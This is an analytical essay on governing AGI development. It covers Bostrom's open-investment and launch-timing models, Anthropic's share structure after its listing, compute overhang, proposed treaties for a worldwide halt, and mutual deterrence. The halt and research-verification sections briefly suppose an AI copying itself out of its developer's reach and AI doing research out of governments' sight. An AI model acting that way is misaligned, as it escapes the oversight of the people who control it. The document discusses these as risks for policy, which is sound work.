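Even where every share has one vote, someone other than the owner may cast it. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest companies. He compares them to elected politicians, who also make decisions for other people. But voters usually choose politicians for the decisions they will make, while many savers choose index funds for their low fees.

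Profits might matter less than control. Bostrom considers whether AGI could create so much wealth that one investor could meet everyone's ordinary needs by giving away 0.1% of it. He doesn't rely on this, partly because people also care about how much they have compared with others, and may not believe beforehand that such wealth is coming. If it did come, the important question would be who decides what AGI does, and the Gini coefficient of share ownership doesn't measure that.

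### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, which provides a partial test of investor-owned development. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic expected to give small investors up to 20% of the offering, compared with 5% to 10% in a typical large American listing. They could apply for shares in the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Britain, Switzerland and nine other European countries, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*. Indian investors couldn't apply, but they could buy shares once trading began.

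Foreign governments could invest in Anthropic before its listing. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reports that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in 2025. Singapore's fund, GIC, invested more than $4.5 billion and became one of the largest investors, but it owned only about 1% of the company before the listing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026).

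China is the rival it is most important to reassure under Bostrom's model, but institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong could not take part in the offering. This was partly because of American rules on the arms trade, according to a Bloomberg report in Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. Some investors looked for ways to take part through offshore companies. After the rocket company SpaceX listed under similar restrictions, Chinese investors could buy its shares on the open market, so the exclusion may not prevent ownership entirely. But a government that has to work around restrictions to buy shares has little reason to trust that its property is safe.

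Class A shares, the kind the public could buy, gave investors very little control. Each has one vote, but together they have only 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A single Class F share has the other 50.1%, and Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that this share's weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues more stock. A company run by the seven founders owns the Class F share, and they decide by majority how to vote it, so Dario Amodei can't use it alone.

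Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven founders voted together, they could cast about 61% of the votes. Seven large technology partners, including Nvidia and Google, got even less say than the public. They agreed to buy $26 billion of stock that carries no general voting rights, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*.

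The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the shareholders, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trust has no stake in the profits, and it can replace the directors it elects but can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO*.

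We can apply Bostrom's measure to these votes. Suppose the founders' special share gives seven people a fraction *a* of the votes, and the rest are spread as unequally as the world's shares, with a coefficient *g*. Seven people are a negligible fraction of humanity, so the coefficient for all the votes is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*).

With *a* at 0.501 and *g* between 0.90 and 0.92, the result is 0.95 to 0.96, about the same as Bostrom's figure for a project that belonged to all Americans. This understates the inequality, because whoever has 50.1% of the votes wins every question decided by a simple majority. A real national project would also be more unequal than its figure suggests, since Americans wouldn't have equal influence over it.

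All of this is technically consistent with Bostrom's model, which allows founders to hold special shares. He even suggests such shares as a way to get companies to list without giving up their mission. But he also says that votes should ideally be widely distributed, which conflicts with giving founders special control. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. If ordinary shareholders had the votes, they might insist on faster development and higher profits. Spreading control among investors could therefore weaken the restraint that a safety-minded founder or trustee might exercise, but if the founders keep control, everyone else has to trust them.

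The listing also came without the government promises that Bostrom's model requires. Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a national security risk, and in June the government had used export controls to shut down its leading model. Investors bought the shares anyway, which suggests that many of them will accept political risk for a chance at the profits. We can't infer from this whether owning some of the stock would lead a rival government to slow its own AGI project.

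### Judging the model against feasible alternatives

Bostrom's main defence of open investment is that critics should compare it with realistic alternatives. He admits that people in poor countries would have little influence over an American AGI company, but argues that they would plausibly have even less over a secret national project or a company that never sold shares to the public. A perfectly fair project under the United Nations might be better, but he sees little chance that the countries and companies now in the lead would agree to it.

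Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects that the model rewards founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. He turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he didn't want to endorse another AI company. Bostrom replies that these people invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily, as long as the rates stayed well below 100%. Such taxes would prevent founders from keeping everything, but they wouldn't resolve the worry about incentives, since the next founder would still expect to become enormously rich.

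Another commenter fears that people inside a company could make a superintelligence serve them at the expense of other shareholders. Bostrom points out that officials abuse their positions too, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He also describes a "dual veto", in which both the company and the government would have to approve a dangerous step, whereas in a national project only the government would. This helps when the two disagree, but gives no protection when they want the same thing, such as beating China or helping each other stay in power.

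Some critics doubt that the model could work in China, where the state limits foreign investment and has a strong hold over companies. According to Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, Bostrom answers that this makes the model less likely there, but no less desirable. The distinction is reasonable but hard to reconcile with his main defence, that critics can't appeal to an ideal United Nations project because it is unlikely. The same objection applies if he appeals to a Chinese company with secure foreign shareholders.

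The same rule applies to the American version. Algon's comparison, which partly follows Bostrom's opinions and partly fills gaps in them, rates power concentration as low even if only one company builds AGI. Anthropic's listing suggests a less attractive version is more likely, in which much of the world can share in the profits, but a few insiders hold the votes and China is kept at a distance. The rule also applies to MacAskill's consortium. In its feasible version, the United States may keep more control than he hopes.

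The feasible company has the practical advantage over the feasible consortium because it already exists. The consortium would give other governments the power to block a decision, which Anthropic's shareholders don't have. People who worry mostly about delay have reason to prefer the company, and those who worry mostly about one country or a few people controlling superintelligence have reason to prefer the consortium, if its consent rules survive the negotiations. Neither model helps someone who thinks nobody should build AGI yet. Bostrom agrees that open investment would be the wrong choice for such a person, and his paper leaves aside whether developing AGI is desirable.

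## Building soon or waiting

Whoever builds AGI also has to decide when to build it. Waiting gives researchers more time to make it safe, but in the meantime people die of diseases it might have cured, and the world risks wars and pandemics it might have prevented. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs these effects of waiting in a series of models. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

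The models count only the interests of people who are already alive. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, while an impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom doesn't define AGI and superintelligence precisely, because his argument doesn't depend on the exact boundary between them. He treats the launch as a single event that either succeeds or kills everyone.

### Launching now or never

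The simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

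(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so the risk would have to be below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would be 67%.

These thresholds are high because the alternative is never building superintelligence, which few people want. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building it eventually, according to Bostrom. Accepting a high risk over never building it doesn't imply that we should build it soon. Similarly, a patient might be right to prefer an operation with a 90% death rate to no operation, but foolish to have it now if waiting a year would bring a better surgeon.

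### When waiting stops paying

The next model allows a later launch. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, so average remaining life after success is 1/*m*₁. The risk that a launch kills everyone is *p*, and safety research reduces it at a rate *r* per year.

Suppose the world postpones the launch by a short time Δ. The risk falls by *rp*Δ, and each unit of avoided risk is worth a whole post-launch life, 1/*m*₁. People also live through the extra time itself, which adds Δ. But a fraction *m*₀Δ of them die before the launch, and each of these loses a 1 − *p* chance of the long life. Dividing everything by Δ, waiting pays as long as

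rp/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives the risk at which waiting stops paying:

acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

In an appendix, Bostrom gets the same result by writing total life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding the date that maximizes it. If the starting risk is *p*₀, the wait is (1/r) × ln(p₀ / acceptable risk).

With 40 years of life before the launch and 1,400 after it, *m*₀ is 0.025 and *m*₁ is about 0.0007. If *r* is 0.1, the acceptable risk is about 19%, and a starting risk of 50% takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. Bostrom gives 9.4 years because he assumes the risk falls by 10% each year, which is a continuous rate of 0.105. If *r* is zero, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 97%, the same threshold as when the only choice is to launch now or never.

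The rule sets a level of risk rather than a date, so the remaining wait gets shorter as the risk falls. This answers a commenter who worried that people who recalculated every year would always find they should wait another three years.

Raising the 1,400 years to a million would hardly matter, although another commenter called the figure arbitrary and thought that a million would make an immediate launch the better choice in almost every case. With *r* at 0.1, the acceptable risk could never exceed 20%, however long people lived after the launch, because the main drawback of waiting is the chance of dying before the launch. But a much smaller medical gain would matter a lot. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be under 7%, and the wait from a 50% starting risk would be about 20 years.

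Nobody has measured *r*, and the answer depends heavily on it. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 3.9 years if the risk falls by half each year and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. If it falls by only 1% a year, Bostrom's model favours launching at once, because too many people would die before the delay achieved much. So someone who is pessimistic about alignment can't assume that the model supports a long delay. With a 95% starting risk and no safety progress, the best date is still today, while progress of 1% a year makes it worth waiting 31 years. (The paper prints 14.3 years for that last case, a slip that a commenter found by recomputing the table.)

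### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes distant years count for less. The centuries after a successful launch lose far more of their value than the next few decades do, and the acceptable risk falls from 19% to 16%. If life after the launch is also better than life now, delay postpones the improvement, which favours an earlier date.

Finally, people may dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this by making each extra year worth slightly less than the one before, at a rate he takes from health economics.

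| Best wait before launching | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| With the discount rate, and life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| With both of these and aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

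When safety improves slowly, these assumptions can change the wait by decades. Aversion to risk has a small effect. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, the risk at the best date is about 21% with risk aversion and about 25% without it. Research on how people value extra years covers lives of ordinary length, so applying it to lives of a thousand years is a guess.

A better future can also justify only so much risk. With a 3% discount rate and *r* at 0.1, launching at a risk above about 35% wouldn't be worthwhile even if life after the launch were infinitely good, because waiting would improve the chance of ever reaching that life.

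### The old and the young

The best launch date depends on how long a person can expect to live. Suppose again that the starting risk is 50% and *r* is 0.1. Under the waiting rule, someone with 10 years left should want a launch almost immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years.

Bostrom adds that poor and miserable people have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and more to gain. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for society as a whole to build it is therefore earlier. He rejects the view that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life, which would give more weight to the young and favour a longer wait. He argues that extra years seem unattractive mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, and superintelligence might remove both.

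### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress just after AGI arrives, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

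In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 39% when AGI arrives. The best pause before full deployment is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 20%, a larger drop than in the five years before AGI.

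If leaders could also choose when AGI arrives, their best choice in this scenario would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Launching five years sooner would raise the risk from about 20% to about 26%, but it would prevent the deaths of the roughly 12% of people alive today who would otherwise die during those five years.

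The strategy depends on the pause. If developers hurried to AGI and then launched it without pausing, the risk would be the original 50%, compared with 39% if they had neither hurried nor paused. The people who decide to hurry now can't guarantee that whoever reaches AGI will pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm pauses only if it is far enough ahead and the danger is serious enough, and Bostrom says that today's leads are a few months. The strategy also assumes a burst of safety progress, which is plausible, but without it there would be little reason to hurry.

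If Greg Brockman was right in September that AGI is here, the time to hurry is over. In Bostrom's scenarios where AGI is available from the start, the best pause is about four months if the risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

Medical progress without AGI would justify longer pauses, because fewer people would die during them. In one scenario with AGI available now and a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fell at once to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects in the comments that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, though it could save many of the same lives. Replying to a similar comment, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would favour waiting, but said that progress had been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might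 speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

### Counting future generations

On an impersonal view, waiting does much less harm, because deaths from old age are a loss to the people who die but do not end humanity. The relevant background risk is that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before the launch. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model in which Binder weighs this risk against the risk of the launch itself.

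Call the yearly background risk *h*. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

e⁻ʰᵗ × (1 − p).

Waiting a little longer reduces this chance in proportion to *h*(1 − *p*) and increases it in proportion to *rp*. The two are equal when

p = h / (h + r).

If *h* is 0.1% a year and *r* is again 0.1, the acceptable risk is about 1%. A starting risk of 50% takes about 39 years to fall to that level.

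The table compares this wait with the wait that is best for people alive today. All its figures are illustrative and follow from these assumptions.

| | Launch now | Wait 9.5 years | Wait 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| Share of people alive today who die before the launch | 0% | 21% | 62% |
| Average remaining life of people alive today | 700 years | 899 years | 545 years |
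| Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | 50% | 80% | 95% |

Waiting 39 years is the best of these options for humanity's survival and the worst for people alive today. The starting risk and the rate of safety progress are the same throughout, so the 30-year difference comes from a value judgement about whose lives count, and people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree that much about when to launch.

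Other dangers matter as well. If the background risk were 1% a year, the acceptable risk would be about 9% and the wait 17 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues more generally that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else that could destroy humanity, and to increase it otherwise. It predicts that some of those other risks will come from future technologies such as synthetic biology, so *h* might rise during a long wait. A government that cared mainly about its own survival would also use a higher *h*, because a war could destroy it without destroying humanity. It would therefore accept a more dangerous launch than humanity should.

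People can give weight to future generations while still caring about their own lives. One commenter recalculated Bostrom's simple timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from roughly 19% to 6%. These people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. Every case in the main table now had a wait of at least four years.

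This makes it hard to defend an early launch on the grounds that most people care more about themselves than about their distant descendants. As evidence of this, another commenter cites falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. habryka, a critic of the paper, replies that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone lived happily. Both could be right, but the recalculation shows that even a modest concern for the future can delay the launch by a decade, so defending an early launch requires the stronger claim that people hardly care about the future at all.

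*why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the EA Forum, argues against giving extinction so much more weight than ordinary risks. It traces that weighting to Bostrom's own essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Bostrom has not abandoned the earlier argument. He planned to cover the impersonal view in the new paper too, but left it for later work that he says he may never do.

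In an economic model that Bostrom also summarises, Jones (2024) calculates how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The result depends strongly on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. If rich people gain little from more income, growth soon stops being worth a risk to their lives. But if the AI also lowers death rates, the acceptable total risk rises greatly, because people are then risking years of life to gain more years of life. The high levels of acceptable risk in Bostrom's models therefore depend largely on AGI lengthening lives, and someone who expects it to bring mainly wealth should accept much less risk.

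### Is life expectancy the right measure?

Bostrom's models assume that everyone gets the longer life. A commenter asks what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. If each of them gained 1,360 years, the average for all of humanity would rise by less than five hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. If a tenth of people got the treatment, the highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never would be about 77%, compared with 97% if everyone got it.

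That is still a high average threshold, but nine tenths of humanity would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit. The argument that a launch helps the poor and the sick also fails if they can't get the medicine. Bostrom considers only how the launch date affects different groups and sets aside other questions about who gains. Those questions are hard to separate from timing, because whoever owns AGI would have a large say in who receives its benefits.

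An average also doesn't show how a risk is shared. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could more generally stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter points out that a 97% chance that everyone dies would then count the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the rest live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second case monstrous, but it would at least leave survivors who could have descendants.

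Bostrom replied that the 97% figure was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. He also thinks that deliberately killing part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. His reply is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that the calculation alone isn't enough to decide what risk to accept.

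Death is the worst outcome in the models. Another critic warns of a worse one that seems to be growing more likely, in which a few people align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, perhaps for very long lives. Including this outcome would lower every threshold, because living longer would make it worse. It would also make waiting more attractive, but only if people used the time to prevent power concentration as well as improve alignment.

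### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the models leave out most of what people want. He expects that an average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth accepting for a life of a thousand years, would react with disbelief rather than answer 20% or even 1%. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly argues that a count of healthy years doesn't capture people's wishes for their children to be happy, the world to continue and life to remain understandable.

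Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can support building soon as well as waiting, because people who want their children to be safe may also want their parents to be cured. He thought AI could help people understand the world better. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue matters, but said it belongs in the analysis he had put off. This omission is large, since the 10% sacrifice shows how much even a weak version of that wish can change the date.

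Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life. Bostrom wrote in reply to Kulveit that analysing a trade-off can inform a choice no matter who ought to make it, just as a patient can use a doctor's estimates and still make the decision. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is not fully legitimate.

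Even with majority consent, a launch would impose the risk on children and on everyone who voted against it. If the majority voted to wait, some sick people who would gladly have taken the chance would die. But a vote would at least test whether people share the values built into the models, which can't be learned from the models alone.

Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and fears that Dario Amodei will use it to justify racing ahead. Bostrom does favour reaching AGI quickly in many scenarios. But in his models, a pause of a year or more is better at risks that many researchers consider realistic, so a company that quoted only the argument for speed would be leaving out part of his results. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

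### Takeoff speed and unused computing power

A real launch may not be a single event. AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or over decades. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014) that a slow takeoff would probably be safer. Safety researchers would have time to study systems close to the dangerous ones instead of guessing what those will look like. Many more people would also see the danger and might work much harder to prevent it.

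Takeoff speed, or how quickly AGI becomes superintelligent, is separate from when AGI arrives. AGI could arrive in 2060 and become superintelligent within a week, or arrive next year and take a decade to do so. Delaying AGI gives researchers more time with weaker systems, whereas a slow takeoff gives them more time with AGI itself. The pause in Bostrom's two-stage plan would provide that time deliberately, but developers would have to stop improving AGI just when it could help them most.

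A pause could also make the later takeoff more abrupt. If governments stopped companies from training larger models but chips and algorithms kept improving, unused computing power would accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available for training doubles every year. Without a pause, developers use each doubling as it comes, and people have a year to learn what the new systems can do. After a five-year pause, developers could jump to 32 times the original computing power, skipping four generations of AI that would have given some warning. In an extreme case Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also lists accumulated hardware among the factors that could make AI more dangerous.

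Suppose safety research would reduce the risk by 10% a year, but accumulating computing power adds back 4%, so that *r* in the waiting rules is 0.06 instead of 0.1. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait for people alive today hardly changes, at 9.3 years, but the launch then carries a risk of 29% instead of 19%. On the impersonal view, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait grows from 39 years to 57. So the build-up of computing power makes waiting less effective, but doesn't necessarily shorten the best wait. Waiting would stop making the launch safer only if the build-up added risk at least as fast as research removed it.

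One commenter replies that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. Stopping both would remove most of the problem, but it is a much larger restriction because companies need chips to run the models they already sell. A partial pause might still slow chip production by reducing demand.

The same argument can favour building AGI early, when limited computing power might keep the takeoff slow. But this advantage disappears if developers reach AGI sooner by buying far more chips, as Forethought's international project would.

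A short pause after AGI arrives would leave less time for chips to accumulate. If available computing power doubled every year, it would grow by a factor of about 2.5 in 1.3 years. Algorithms could improve much faster if AGI worked on them throughout the pause, so developers would have to stop it from doing most AI research while still letting it help with safety. Outsiders would find this restriction much harder to check than whether a new data centre is running.

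## A worldwide halt or mutual deterrence

A pause by one country achieves little if its rivals keep going. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A longer delay would require restraining everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, proposes doing this by treaty, while others expect states to restrain each other with threats.

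### An off switch before a halt

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the capacity to stop AI development before deciding whether to use it. This "off switch", as they call it, would consist of the technical means, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Building it wouldn't commit anyone to using it, so people who doubt that AI will escape human control could still support it as a defence against terrorism. Its use could range from stopping one kind of activity for a few months to stopping all frontier development for decades.

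A small part of such a switch already exists, as the American government showed when it shut down Fable 5. But it couldn't have stopped a Chinese company from training a better model.

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. The first deals with any emergency that prompted the halt, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's reach. The second is a pause of months or a few years, mainly to give time to negotiate and set up monitoring. The United States could begin this pause alone if it had a long enough lead. The third is a moratorium that might last for decades and would have to cover the whole world.

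### What the treaty would restrict

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, so nobody could legally train an equally capable model by the same methods. MacAskill's treaty for an international project would set its threshold a thousand times higher than this limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low.

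To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and they would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many chip owners besides the leading companies. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

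A limit on computing power gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in just over four years, and developers could then train it without asking permission. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten that time to about 14 months.

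The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or monitoring less reliable. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but think a halt would fail without it. Governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. This might be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers the need for computing power to test ideas, which should make secret work harder, and the likely automation of AI research, which should make it easier because an AI could do a researcher's work out of governments' sight.

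### Can governments still stop?

Barnett lists developments that could rule out a halt. The spread of chips to unknown places would be hard to reverse, and the discovery of better training methods almost impossible. Creating a dangerous model would also be nearly irreversible. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure a rival, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

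Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor, even if it couldn't cause a catastrophe itself. Scher and colleagues meant their treaty to take effect before AI could automate AI research. Now that Claude leads about a quarter of research and development at Anthropic, it may be too late for a treaty that doesn't restrict the use of existing models. Governments might have to monitor how people use them, which would be more intrusive and could remove some of the benefits that made a halt easier to accept.

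Nobody can tell when a halt will stop being possible, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could track chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy it. They could also limit chip-making equipment to a few countries and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. None of these measures would stop AI development, and many would also help a government that only wanted to slow it or enforce export controls.

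### How long a halt could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower. Cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But if computing power keeps growing during the pause, a cheater can reach the frontier at which AI development was frozen sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond.

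In Gan's example, the countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Safety research that both sides carry out and can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. The 1.3-year pause (about 16 months) that Bostrom's model recommends in one scenario would fit within all these limits, but his longer waits of nine years or more would exceed them. The figures depend on the example, but the mechanism explains why a moratorium lasting decades would have to restrict chips and research as well as training runs.

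Barnett and Scher would lift the moratorium once people had justified confidence that further development wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers might first need a record of solving problems over several years and broad agreement that their methods work on superintelligence. The world might also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, supervised global project to continue the work.

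Treaties rarely contain conditions like these. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that defined when the whole agreement should end because it had achieved its purpose. The treaties mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Ideally, a condition for ending the halt would be easy to check and would track the danger. A fixed date is easy to check, but it has no connection to whether AI is safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because stronger systems could be dangerous even if current ones were harmless. Someone could also deliberately cause an accident to prolong the halt.

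Finke recommends that the halt last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for continuing development. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members could stay ahead of an outsider that started building one.

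A treaty with an exit clause would be easier to sign than one without, but also easier to abandon. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The rule for what happens when governments disagree about ending the halt matters even more. If the halt ends unless everyone renews it, one impatient government can restart the race. If it continues until everyone agrees to lift it, one government can block AGI indefinitely, even after researchers have made it safe.

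### What a halt would cost

The largest drawback of a worldwide halt is that it would delay AGI's benefits, although people could still use current AI and build narrow systems, for example in medicine. The United States would also give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and investors who had counted on continued progress would lose money.

How much safety the delay would add depends on how well alignment research can advance without more capable AI to study. If Bostrom is right that it will advance fastest just after AGI arrives, a halt before then would give researchers extra time when they could make the least use of it. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI might not be able to solve the alignment problem quickly, and that more capable AGI would be more dangerous to use. They also doubt that developers could be confident the AI was helping. So the two sides disagree about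 whether the first AGI would be a research tool or already too dangerous to build. Safety research on today's models can't settle this, although a failure to align those models reliably is some reason for caution.

Monitoring chips and researchers would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the default path is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their comparison is convincing if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is decades away might prefer to build only the off switch rather than accept intrusive monitoring now to prevent a distant danger.

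A halt also creates an incentive to cheat. A member could run a secret project, or a country outside the treaty could keep developing AGI. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but even a cooperative halt would ultimately depend on the threat that they could disrupt the project themselves if these failed.

### Holding rivals back by threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes that threat the main restraint. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, because an uncontrolled one would endanger everyone and a controlled one might let the rival dominate everyone else. They therefore expect states to threaten to disable any project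 that looks like a bid for dominance, and each state to hold back because it expects the others to act.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war, and argues that it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep deterrence stable, the paper recommends that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening each country's own economy and armed forces.

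Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses by companies can't change the competition between governments, which see AI as a way to gain military dominance. No higher authority protects states from each other, so each one puts its own strength first. On this reasoning, a government that promised to stop would have to trust rivals that have strong reasons to continue in secret. This is a strong objection to a pause that depends on promises, but a treaty with inspections and penalties would weaken it.

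Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he recalls an argument he made with two colleagues that neither the United States nor China could disable the other's hundreds of relevant sites without using nuclear weapons. Governments also wouldn't know when to act, because AI improves in many small steps and intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable. Each side would watch the other nervously for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistake could start a war. A state that thought it could finish before anyone stopped it would have a reason to hurry.

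Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. They also expect it to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project looks like. They don't reject deterrence entirely, since an unrestrained race could also lead to war and deterrence might at least buy time for safety research.

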